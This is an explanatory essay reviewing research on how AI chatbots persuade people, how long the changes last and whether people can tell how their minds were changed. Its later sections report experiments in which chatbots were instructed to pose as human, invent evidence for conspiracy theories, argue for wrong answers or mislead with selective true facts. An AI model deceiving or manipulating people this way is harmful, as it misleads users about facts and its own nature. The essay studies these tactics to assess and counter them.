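David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation with a canvasser reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers encouraged voters to recall being judged for being different and to imagine how a transgender person might feel. *Deep canvassing using AI* describes an attempt to automate this kind of conversation, this time about immigration. Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 US election campaign, 30–40% of the initial effect remained. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces also changed readers' views, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effects were still present a month later.

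The figure most often quoted for election campaigns is that a third of the effect survives, but the calculation behind it is unusual. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then contacted the participants again more than a month later. They didn't simply divide one group difference by another. For each person, they used the change in rating immediately after the conversation to predict the change that remained at follow-up:

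later rating − first rating = a + b × (rating after the chat − first rating) + c × first rating

If b is 1, all of the immediate change lasted, and if b is 0, none of it did. The estimate of b was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. The ordinary comparison between groups gave 26%, which was not significantly different from zero.

Their method has an advantage because faded effects are hard to detect. Lin and colleagues simulated experiments under 400 combinations of assumptions. The usual comparison found a significant delayed effect in 41% of them, while their method found significant persistence in 85%. But b includes every lasting change, whatever caused it. Someone might ignore the chatbot, reconsider a candidate while typing, and stick with the new rating, which would raise b even though the chatbot's arguments had no effect. Lin and colleagues think such cases very unlikely to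 matter, since only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. Even so, the lower figure is closer to a retention share.

Comparing people with their own starting points can also mislead. Sheen (2025), in the University of Waterloo master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed people for 18 weeks after GPT-3.5 had argued for a legal market in kidneys. Sheen chose the subject partly because most economists favour such a market and most of the public doesn't. Sheen reports that the change persisted at 18 weeks, on the evidence that the treated group had risen significantly, from 3.95 to 4.27 on a nine-point scale, while the control group's change, from 3.61 to 3.57, was not significant.

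That doesn't establish that the two groups differed, and when Sheen compared their changes directly, the difference wasn't significant at either seven or 18 weeks. But this doesn't show that the effect had vanished. The remaining gap of 0.36 points isn't negligible compared with the initial rise of a little over half a point, but the ratings of 350 people varied too much to distinguish it from chance.

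The table compares these follow-ups. A dash means the article's main text or abstract gives no return rate. For Chen and Sheen, the immediate effect includes people who didn't return, so the shares for both are approximate.

| Study | Topic | Delay | Return rate | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | 86% | About 100% |
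| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | UK political issues | 1 month | — | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | Over 1 month | 84% | 26% between groups; 34% by regression |
| Chen and colleagues | College fees for undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | 66% | 57% for the chatbot; 56% for the video |
| *Deep canvassing using AI* | Immigration | 5 weeks | — | 30–40% |
| Sheen | Legal kidney markets | 1, 7 and 18 weeks | 79%, 71% and 55% | About 62% at 1 week; no detectable effect later |
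| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK policy stances | 5 to 10 months | About 69% | 14% for AI; 5% for humans |

Changes in political opinion seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If they lost the same fraction every month, 40% remaining after one month would mean 16% after two and about 0.01% after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14% after about ten months. They used newer models than the one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, but both studies recruited British adults online to discuss British policies, so the comparison is reasonable. Under a rule that required a third of the effect to survive, the same conversation with a chatbot might therefore pass after one month and fail after ten.

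The conspiracy result is harder to explain. The effect may have lasted because the chatbot addressed the specific evidence each person gave. Someone who learns an ordinary explanation for a strange photograph may never find the photograph convincing again. Political opinions also face constant pressure from news, friends and campaigns, while few people hear new arguments about the moon landings in a typical month. The studies also used different models, questions and participants, so the gap between 100% and 40% can't be attributed to the topic alone.

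### Why careful thought should make a change last

The main theoretical reason to expect good persuasion to last is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. People elaborate on an argument when they think it through, for example by comparing it with what they already know or looking for objections. They do this more when the subject matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to consider it. Petty and Cacioppo called this the central route to persuasion. On the peripheral route, people rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments.

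The model predicts that changes made through the central route will last longer and better resist later counterarguments. Someone who has worked through the case for 20 mph limits has connected it to other things they know, such as how far a car travels before it stops, so they can reconstruct the argument after forgetting the exact words. If they were only impressed by a confident speaker, they have little to support the new belief once the impression fades.

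Costello and colleagues use the model in reverse, taking the durability of their effect as a sign that participants had seriously considered the arguments. This is reasonable as one clue among several, but people may also keep a belief because they have told their friends about it, because it suits their politics, or because nobody has challenged it since.

Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect their AI's effects to fade faster than those of human persuaders. The AI sent its long replies almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, so people talking to the AI may have had less time to think of objections. The number of claims it made could also have acted as a peripheral cue, since a long list of facts can make a case look strong to someone who doesn't examine any of them.

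The AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, so its effect did not fade faster. Perhaps people thought about its messages more carefully than the speed of those messages would suggest. The AI's larger number of claims also gave each person more chances to find one memorable. But so little of either effect remained at ten months that the study could easily have missed a real difference in fading. A better test would compare the ordinary AI with the version that Hackenburg and colleagues restricted to the debaters' speed and message length, after a few weeks, when more of each effect is left to measure.

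Other comparisons give the prediction little support. Chen's participants responded to a chatbot's arguments or just listened to a moving story on video, yet the two effects faded almost identically. Sheen assigned people to chatbots that argued from the general good, from moral duty, from emotion or through a story. After seven weeks, only the story group still differed significantly from its starting point, but the groups didn't reliably differ from one another. These results don't refute the model, because people can think hard about a story or give an argument little thought. But researchers can't use the retention share to infer how much people thought.

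### Whether a lasting change is a legitimate one

Durability helps answer the objection that participants in persuasion experiments might move a slider because they have guessed what the researchers want, or because they are paying too little attention to answer consistently. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, it is hard to see why either would produce a difference between groups many months later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, also treats the third of the original shifts that survived as an answer to the suspicion that the shifts were volatile and inconsequential.

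Showing that a change in belief is real does not show that it is legitimate. To conclude that, we must also assume that a lasting change must have come from careful thought and that careful thought protects people from manipulation. The evidence for the first assumption is weak. The second fails even if the elaboration likelihood model is entirely right, because the model describes how much people think, not whether what they think about is true. Daniel might spend an hour considering the trial that never took place, comparing the town with his own and working out how many injuries a similar scheme would prevent. The model would then predict that his false belief will last.

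Chen and colleagues' experiment contains something close to a known-groups test. They told one version of their chatbot to identify itself as an AI and another to claim to be human, so the second version deceived every participant who talked to it. If durability revealed deception, the second version's effect should have faded faster. The two versions were equally persuasive at first, and after five weeks the one that claimed to be human was ahead by 0.018 scale points. That difference is well within what chance could produce, since the standard error (the typical size of chance errors in an estimate) was 0.038. People who care whether they are talking to a machine would object to the deception, but researchers could not have detected it from the later ratings.

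The test covers only lies about the persuader's identity. Such lies don't change the arguments, and the effect of citing a made-up trial might fade differently. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* includes a chatbot instructed to use fabricated information, but the paper's one-month follow-up covered a different model in an earlier experiment. The instructions also raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

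Legitimate changes can also fade. If Ruth forgets the casualty figures and drifts back to 40, a low retention share reflects her memory, not a fault in the chatbot. She might also go back to 40 because she has read a careful study of bus delays. The survey would record the same number whether she had lost information or gained it.

People can also forget the evidence and keep the opinion. In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who vividly remembered their conversation had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People forget the reasons for many of their sound opinions, so this result doesn't show that the persuasion was superficial. Someone can read widely about a medicine, weigh the evidence, decide that it is safe, and a year later remember only the conclusion.

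False beliefs can last for years, and Costello and colleagues note that conspiracy beliefs are notoriously persistent. If lasting were enough to make a belief legitimate, the conspiracy theories their participants already believed would count as legitimate too. The chatbot's influence looks legitimate because of separate evidence about its accuracy. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of its conversations as true and the other as misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really took place, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments on mind control, and the chatbot didn't significantly reduce their belief. Those cases made up only 1.2% of the total, but they are better evidence of whether the persuasion depended on what was true than another two months of follow-up would be.

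The election experiment shows why the same inference would be risky elsewhere. One of its chatbots told a participant that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, although her 2024 campaign no longer did. An automated fact-checker gave the statement 25 out of 100 for accuracy. The third of the effect that lasted is an average across conversations with and without such errors, so it doesn't show whether the people who heard accurate claims were the ones who stayed persuaded.

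Conversations with an AI can leave people with lasting doubt about their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried either to bolster people's political views or to undermine them. The AI reduced people's confidence but did not increase it, and the effects lasted for up to 21 days. Lower confidence is an improvement for someone who was overconfident about housing policy, but a loss for someone who had good reasons and now vaguely feels that something must be wrong with those reasons.

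An influence that fades can still do harm. The extra money that the AI raised for Save the Children went to the charity even though participants were no more generous a few months later. Similarly, a false story can change someone's vote on Thursday even if they forget the story by Sunday. How long an influence lasts matters when estimating its effect on people over time, but when they act may matter more.

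### When people forget the source

A message from a distrusted source can become more persuasive over time. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on several subjects, including whether it was yet possible to build a nuclear-powered submarine. They told some students that the submarine article came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Across the articles, the trusted sources changed more minds at first. Four weeks later, that advantage had disappeared, partly because the distrusted sources had gained influence.

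Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. A common explanation is that people remember a message longer than the reason to discount it, or that the connection between the two weakens. Herbert Kelman and Hovland supported this in 1953 by reminding some people of the source before asking for their opinions again, which restored the difference between trusted and distrusted sources. Later research suggests that the effect requires a persuasive message and a reason for distrust strong enough to suppress the message's influence at first. This suppression tends to work best when people learn of the source after reading the message.

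A chatbot could meet those conditions if users find out only afterwards who was behind it. Suppose that Daniel's rating rises to 50 during the conversation, then falls to 42 when he learns that a campaign group wrote the chatbot's instructions. A month later, he remembers that injuries fell in a town that tried 20 mph limits, but not where he heard it, and his rating is 48. If everyone in his group did the same while the control group stayed at 40, the effect would have grown from 2 points to 8. The retention share would be 400%, entirely because people had forgotten their reason to be suspicious.

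Lin and colleagues note that sleeper effects are one reason groups might differ at a follow-up even if the original change did not persist. Their method deliberately excludes these effects by measuring how much of the immediate change survives. The method is sensible for studying persistence, but a safety evaluation that relied on it could miss a chatbot whose influence appeared late.

An effect that grows over time isn't necessarily a sleeper effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people discussed moral judgements with a chatbot that tried to shift those judgements in a particular direction. An index of how far they had moved in that direction rose from 0.087 immediately afterwards to 0.158 two weeks later, but the index for a neutral chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two chatbots grew only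 from 0.107 to 0.128, an increase much too small to interpret in a group of that size.

Kelman and Hovland's experiment suggests a way to check for the problem. Before asking the original question again, researchers could remind half of the participants who had talked to them and on whose behalf. If both halves still answer 48, the source no longer matters much to them. If the reminded half, which includes Daniel, drops back to 42, the higher rating depended on participants forgetting the source.

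## Whether people can tell how their minds were changed

People can lose track of a change of mind in other ways besides forgetting who made an argument. To judge his own case later, Daniel needs to know that he first rated 20 mph limits at 40, that he later rated them at 50, and that a story about a trial changed his mind. Without knowing this, he can still answer a follow-up survey confidently, but his answer will mostly describe how he feels about speed limits today.

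Since long before chatbots existed, psychologists have tested whether people can tell how their minds were changed, usually by changing people's opinions and then asking them what happened. People are worse at this than they expect to be.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

In an experiment published in 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. The students later wrote essays arguing against the view that most of them held. Bem and McConnell then asked some students for their current opinion and others for their original answer. Writing the essay had shifted opinions, but the students didn't notice the change. When asked to recall their original answers, they gave answers that matched the new opinions.

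Bem explained this with self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they have recently said and done. A student who has just written a page against student control has recent evidence that they oppose it, and only faintly remembers the answer they ticked on a questionnaire.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found a similar error in beliefs about a factual question. American undergraduates rated from 1 to 9 how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited back students with firm answers on either side. Seven to eleven weeks after the first survey, 128 of them read a one-sided article of about 1,900 words on the research, which either supported or opposed their belief. They then rated the belief again and tried to recall their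 original rating. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 117 students, who could take notes as if studying for an exam.

The table gives the average ratings, with the believers' scores flipped so that 1 is the firmest belief on either side and 5 means "unsure".

| Experiment and article | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing article | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
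| First, agreeing article | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, opposing article | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, agreeing article | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Every group drifted towards the middle, as one would expect of people chosen for their extreme answers, so the useful comparison is between the two articles. In the first experiment, the opposing article moved beliefs 1.37 points further than the agreeing one, and moved memories of the original belief 0.93 points further. In the second, the figures were 1.42 and 0.88. Memories therefore shifted about two-thirds as far as beliefs, leaving only a third of the change for students to notice. At that rate, Daniel would remember starting at 46 or 47.

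Careful reading didn't seem to help students recall what they used to believe. Those who recognised more of the article's sentences, or who could list more of its evidence, were no better at it. These are null results from fairly small groups, but they don't support the hope that people who think hard about an argument will also keep track of how it changes their beliefs.

Conversation can produce the same error. Wolfe and Williams describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman put high school students into small groups whose members agreed with each other about bussing children to racially integrate schools. One member of each group secretly worked for the researchers and argued strongly for the other side. The students moved towards this person's position, and then recalled their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been.

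One explanation, from the psychologist Michael Ross, is that people reconstruct an earlier opinion by starting from their present one and asking whether they are likely to have changed. For most opinions they assume they haven't, but they can also assume they have. In 1984, Michael Conway and Ross reported that students who had taken an ineffective study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which let them believe they had improved. A follow-up survey that opens with "You may recall that a chatbot changed your mind" could well lead people to overestimate how much they changed.

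Asking people whether they changed their minds doesn't solve the problem, because their answers depend on the same faulty memory. Wolfe and Williams point to research on whether people's views become more extreme after they read arguments on both sides of an issue. In these studies, people often report that their views did, but ratings taken before and after reading tend not to show it.

"Are you glad you changed your mind?" is therefore a strange question for someone who thinks their opinion barely changed. Daniel may say yes because he approves of the opinion he believes he more or less always had. Ruth can make the same error, which tends to make their answers alike. A measure can then fail the known-groups test even though everyone answers honestly.

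### Knowing what caused the change

Even if Daniel remembers his old rating, he still has to say what changed his mind. The classic evidence on whether people can do this comes from a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the pair's position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it could have mattered.

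Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often don't observe its cause. They rely instead on a plausible theory of what makes people do such things, one that a stranger could have supplied. Their explanations are still right when the real cause is also the obvious one. Ruth will probably say that the casualty figures persuaded her, and they probably did. But people are unlikely to say that they changed their minds because the replies were long or because the chatbot flattered them, even when this is true.

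Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the test was unfair. The effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, which no single shopper could do. A woman who said that her pair felt softer may have accurately reported what went through her mind. The objection seems right, and it suggests that participants in persuasion studies can report which arguments they noticed and whether they minded them, but that researchers need randomised comparisons to estimate what changed participants' minds.

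The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how little such reports can reveal about a persuader's method. The researchers instructed their AI to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants then rated their partner on 14 statements covering seven fundraising strategies, and they rated the AI above the professional fundraisers on all 14. The gaps were largest for making definite plans to give (15.0 points on a 100-point scale) and building up from smaller commitments (12.6 points). The AI's assigned strategy came third, at 10.3 points. The AI may have also used the other strategies, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

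If so, a questionnaire about tactics would be a poor way to detect manipulation. A person who feels convinced may report that the persuader used every technique on the list, including the legitimate ones.

### Defending an opinion that someone else supplied

In everyday life nobody can check whether a person's stated reasons are the real ones. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment that could show that some stated reasons were false. People looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in some trials used sleight of hand to swap it for the rejected one. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, sometimes citing a feature that the face they chose didn't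 have.

The researchers called this choice blindness. Such explanations are confabulations, which people offer sincerely although they cannot be true. In later studies, the team reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, and participants accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own.

Those studies couldn't show whether the planted opinions lasted, because the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards and showed people their real answers. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed the debrief by a week. They recruited people on the campus of Lund University in Sweden, 140 for one experiment and 232 for a replication. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements about current Swedish politics, such as that the state should take schools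 back from local councils. The experimenter then went over four answers with them. The software had moved two of these across the midpoint, so someone who had marked 80 out of 100 might find a mark at 25.

All participants had to read each answer aloud and confirm what it meant, and half also had to explain it. Anyone who felt an answer was wrong could press a button and change it, and the experimenter mentioned the button if they hesitated. Participants let 52% of the altered answers stand in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They were more likely to catch a change if their original opinion was confident and extreme. In the second experiment, people who did well on a short test of analytical thinking also caught more changes, but people who said they were engaged in politics did not.

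Participants answered the same questions on paper, mixed with new ones, a few minutes later and again about a week later. Where they had accepted an altered answer, 73% of their new ratings in the first experiment were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original opinion, and 41% still were after a week. In the replication, the figures were 67% and 47%. For unaltered answers, between 11% and 17% crossed the midpoint.

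These percentages overstate the effect somewhat, because the people who accepted a false answer had weaker opinions to begin with. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so the cleanest estimate compares all the altered answers, including those that participants corrected, with the unaltered ones. On that comparison, the trick had a sizeable effect even though it contained no argument. It moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100 within minutes and by about 5 after a week in the first experiment, and by 12 and then 7 in the second.

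Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had defended it with reasons shifted about 50% more than those who had only confirmed it, and a week later their shift was nearly twice as large as the others' (about 20 points against 10). How long they spoke made no detectable difference. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, a doctoral dissertation on choice blindness studies carried out close to real elections, Strandberg also identifies this kind of reasoning as an important part of what changes people's minds.

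This result is a problem for using later approval as a standard. The participants gave reasons for the planted opinion, and many still held it a week later, so they endorsed it by most of the tests a follow-up survey could apply. Asking people to justify their current view before they give a verdict may also entrench that view, since the planted opinions had a larger effect, both immediately and a week later, on people who had to defend them.

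Strandberg and colleagues don't conclude that people are irrational. A record of your own answer is normally good evidence of what you think, and the average shift soon after the trick was about what you would expect if people split the difference between their memory and a conflicting record. They also ask why anyone should want opinions so rigid that no such trick could work. This is a fair defence of the participants, but it gives less reason to trust their verdicts, because a reasonable person with false information about their own past will reach a false conclusion about it.

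The method is also a limited model of persuasion. Participants heard no case for the other side, whereas someone who spends 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot at least knows that it was arguing. Participants were also mostly young and all from one campus.

### Slanted help with writing

That protection disappears when the influence comes from a tool that people are using for something else. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences and consistently favoured one side. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Many of those who used the assistant noticed neither the slant nor any influence on their views.

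Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on subjects such as standardised tests in schools and the death penalty. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most were unaware that it was biased or that it had affected them. The assistant had more influence than similar suggestions presented as ordinary text to read, so exposure to one-sided arguments can't fully explain the effect.

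This closely resembles choice blindness, since in both cases people see words that appear to express their own opinion but partly came from another source. Self-perception theory would predict that their opinions then shift toward those words, but the writing experiments don't establish that self-perception is the mechanism. People may also have found the suggestions convincing.

Researchers can at least ask people who have talked to a persuasive chatbot about that conversation. But if people think of an essay they wrote with an AI assistant as their own work, most will be puzzled when asked whether they accept how the assistant influenced them, and they will have little basis for judging that influence later.

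### Telling true claims from false ones

In an open argument, a person might fail to trace the cause of a change and still notice that the persuader was making things up. Daniel could do this with little insight into his own mind, as long as he was suspicious of the trial. The experiments on political attitudes by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such suspicions are nearly useless as evidence. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense of having been lied to, so one accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in the other. Careless answers and errors by the automated fact-checker would lower the correlation, but only a great deal of error could hide a strong relationship.

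Feeling informed was no better a guide, because false claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's reports that they had learned a lot. When the researchers restricted the AI to the speed and message length of human debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how much they had learned and of how strong the AI's arguments were both fell by about 12 points out of 100. A standard based on whether people later felt better informed would therefore tend to favour whichever chatbot said the most.

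A single conversation gives people little chance to get to know a persuader, and regular users might do better. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge that had two possible answers, one of them correct. American psychology undergraduates first answered 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then each discussed five of these questions with an advisor, which was always GPT-4.5 in the first two experiments. In the first four discussions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

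Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others never did. The table leaves out the advisor that was right half the time.

| Experiment | Feedback on correct answers | Switched for an advisor that had always been right | Switched for an advisor that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

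The rates are lower in the third experiment, whose figures here cover only the students who had full conversations. The fifth question in that experiment was the one students had most confidently answered correctly, whereas in the first two it was one they felt unsure about. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still talked students out of the correct answer in 48% of cases. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so the advisor's record seems to have made no difference to students who couldn't see it.

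Feedback changed this considerably. In the third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, students who received it followed the reliable advisor about three times as often as the unreliable one. They were trusting at first but became less so as the errors mounted. In the first experiment, however, 61% of participants still gave in to an advisor they had just seen fail four times, on a question where they had little basis for disputing its explanation.

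People were somewhat sensitive to the truth. Across the first two experiments, in the very first discussion, before the advisor had a track record, students who disagreed with it switched 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident on these questions, so they presumably knew something that could conflict with a bad argument. The pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the finding in Sweden that confident people caught more of the altered answers. Most people asked about insulation subsidies or casualty figures don't have such knowledge.

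The students' opinions of the advisor give some support for asking people for verdicts. In the second experiment, without any feedback, they rated how often it had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the advisor that was always wrong 4.0 and the one that was always right 3.0, even though they had just followed both about equally often on the fifth question. So a survey might pick up doubts that people don't act on. But the advisor that was wrong half the time also scored 4.0, so the doubts were too vague to distinguish it from the one that was always wrong.

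Students found it even harder to judge the advisor's motives. Even with feedback, those given the consistently wrong advisor rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as someone having told it to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had in fact instructed it to argue for wrong answers, and it could answer the questions correctly when prompted to. Since many definitions of manipulation depend on intent, a person who knows every error in a conversation may still be unable to tell whether it was manipulative.

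These exchanges about puzzles were short, averaging little more than a minute in the first experiment, and the students had less at stake than someone deciding how to vote. On the other hand, people rarely learn the correct answer to a political question moments after discussing it.

### Giving people the record

A good reply to much of this evidence is that, unlike Bem and McConnell's students, participants in an AI study don't have to rely on memory, because the researchers have their original ratings and every word of the conversation. A follow-up survey could show Daniel that he began at 40 and finished at 50, give him the transcript, and only then ask what he thinks of the change.

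Reminding people of their earlier answers should help them remember what they used to think, but the evidence for this is indirect. Long-running surveys of jobs and incomes often do it, a technique called dependent interviewing, and it reduces the number of false changes caused by misremembering. But a job title is easier to recognise than a degree of agreement, and some people may go along with whatever the interviewer reads out.

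Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study accepted about half of the false records of their own answers, so they would probably accept most true ones. Opinions also barely moved over a week when people had reviewed their real answers. But the comparison was with altered answers, not with answers that people hadn't reviewed, so the study doesn't show that the review kept opinions stable.

Seeing a record changed people's opinions, so showing Daniel his original 40 might pull him back towards it without his reconsidering anything, just as a false 25 pulled the Swedish participants. Researchers can reduce this pull by asking for the current rating before they reveal the old one. They can't prevent the record from affecting the verdict that follows, but they can measure the effect by showing the record to a random half of the participants.

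The transcript will probably help less than the ratings. Daniel can reread it to see that the chatbot mentioned a trial, which is useful if he has forgotten why he changed his mind, but he can't learn from it that the trial never happened. The people who missed false claims in the persuasion experiments had read them only minutes earlier, and there is little reason to expect them to do better rereading them months later. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the correct answer restored people's judgement, and it came from outside the conversation.

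A transcript wouldn't show Daniel what changed his mind either. It would contain both the flattery and the casualty figures, and he would have to guess which had worked, using the same folk theories the shoppers used to explain their choice of stockings. Researchers could test a version of the chatbot without the flattery and tell him how much difference the flattery made on average, but he still wouldn't know whether it had affected him.

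A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether showing people records of their earlier session helps them recognize deception. Half the participants would talk with an honest chatbot and half with one that invented evidence. When they returned, researchers would randomly assign people within each half to see nothing, their old ratings, the ratings and transcript, or a transcript with each claim checked. If the records help, people deceived by the second chatbot should become more likely to object, while the others should not. If people in both halves objected more, that would show only that transcripts make people suspicious.

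Someone other than the developer would also need to keep the records. A company that needs good verdicts on its chatbot has an interest in what users believe they used to think. In the Swedish experiments, people accepted about half of the forgeries as their own answers and then gave reasons for them.

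## Testing a changed belief against disclosure and counterarguments

Researchers who mislead participants normally correct them before the study ends, so someone has to tell Daniel that the trial never took place. If the researchers then ask him to rate his belief once more, they can also test whether it lasts after the correction.

Researchers persuade people, measure the change in their belief, challenge the new belief, and measure again. The challenge can be a disclosure about the persuader, for example that it was instructed to argue for one side or that it made up its evidence. It can also be a counterargument about the subject, such as the effect of 20 mph limits on bus timetables. If Daniel went from 40 to 50 and the challenge brings him back to 43, three points of his ten-point change remain. The test is appealing because a well-supported belief should withstand a challenge better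 than a poorly supported one, even if the person can't say how they came to hold it.

### An AI that argued for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used this design in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people whose belief in it was between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against the theory. Three of the researchers had run the 2024 experiment in which an AI durably reduced conspiracy beliefs, and they wanted to know whether an AI could also promote them.

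In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. Since an automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false, the AI was usually about as good at misleading people as at informing them. Changes of at least 40 points were more common toward disbelief (16% of people) than toward belief (7%).

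Participants also rated the misleading AI higher for telling them things they hadn't heard before (6.15 out of 10, against 5.14) and for the strength of its arguments (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84). They found it more collaborative than the other AI and about as unbiased. This may be partly because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so the AI that argued for a theory was partly agreeing with them. But a standard based on how people felt straight after the conversation would have favoured the AI that lied more.

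People who had talked with an AI arguing for a theory then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next, they talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the transcript and the first AI's instructions and told to rebut each false claim. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

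The second experiment used the standard version of GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, and the correction again lowered belief below its starting level, this time by 3.2 points. One participant thought the government might be spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the AI invented evidence for the theory, then fell to 10 after the correction.

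In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares the results with those of the other experiments.

| Experiment | AI | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
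| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Requiring accuracy hardly reduced the AI's effect when it argued against a theory, but removed most of its effect when it argued for one. In about 15% of conversations, the AI that was supposed to promote the theory didn't try, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. When it did try, it still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them innocent, which Costello and colleagues call paltering, so a fact-checker might find no errors in such a conversation.

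In the last experiment, a fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

The fourth experiment also gave the correction to everyone, including people whom the AI had argued out of a theory. The correction reversed the effect of promoting a theory and preserved the effect of debunking one. This is the best evidence in favour of the design, since it is close to a known-groups test and the two groups' results differed. But the groups may not have faced equally hard tests. The correcting AI was instructed to rebut false claims, and GPT-4o presumably treated most of the theories as false. It would therefore have argued against the conclusion of a conversation promoting a theory, whereas after a debunking it could agree with the conclusion and dispute only some of the evidence.

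The same experiment also tested whether people would stand by a changed belief in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok had promoted a theory, the share willing to post in support rose by less than nine points, and the increase was not statistically significant for either model. Belief had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory seemed reluctant to say so in public. They may have had private doubts, or they may have been embarrassed to be seen believing in conspiracies. Daniel might post a false story about speed limits without hesitation,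 because it carries no such stigma.

### Why belief ended below its starting point

In the first experiment, a correction that only removed the false evidence should have returned people's belief to about 55, its level before they heard that evidence, but it fell below that.

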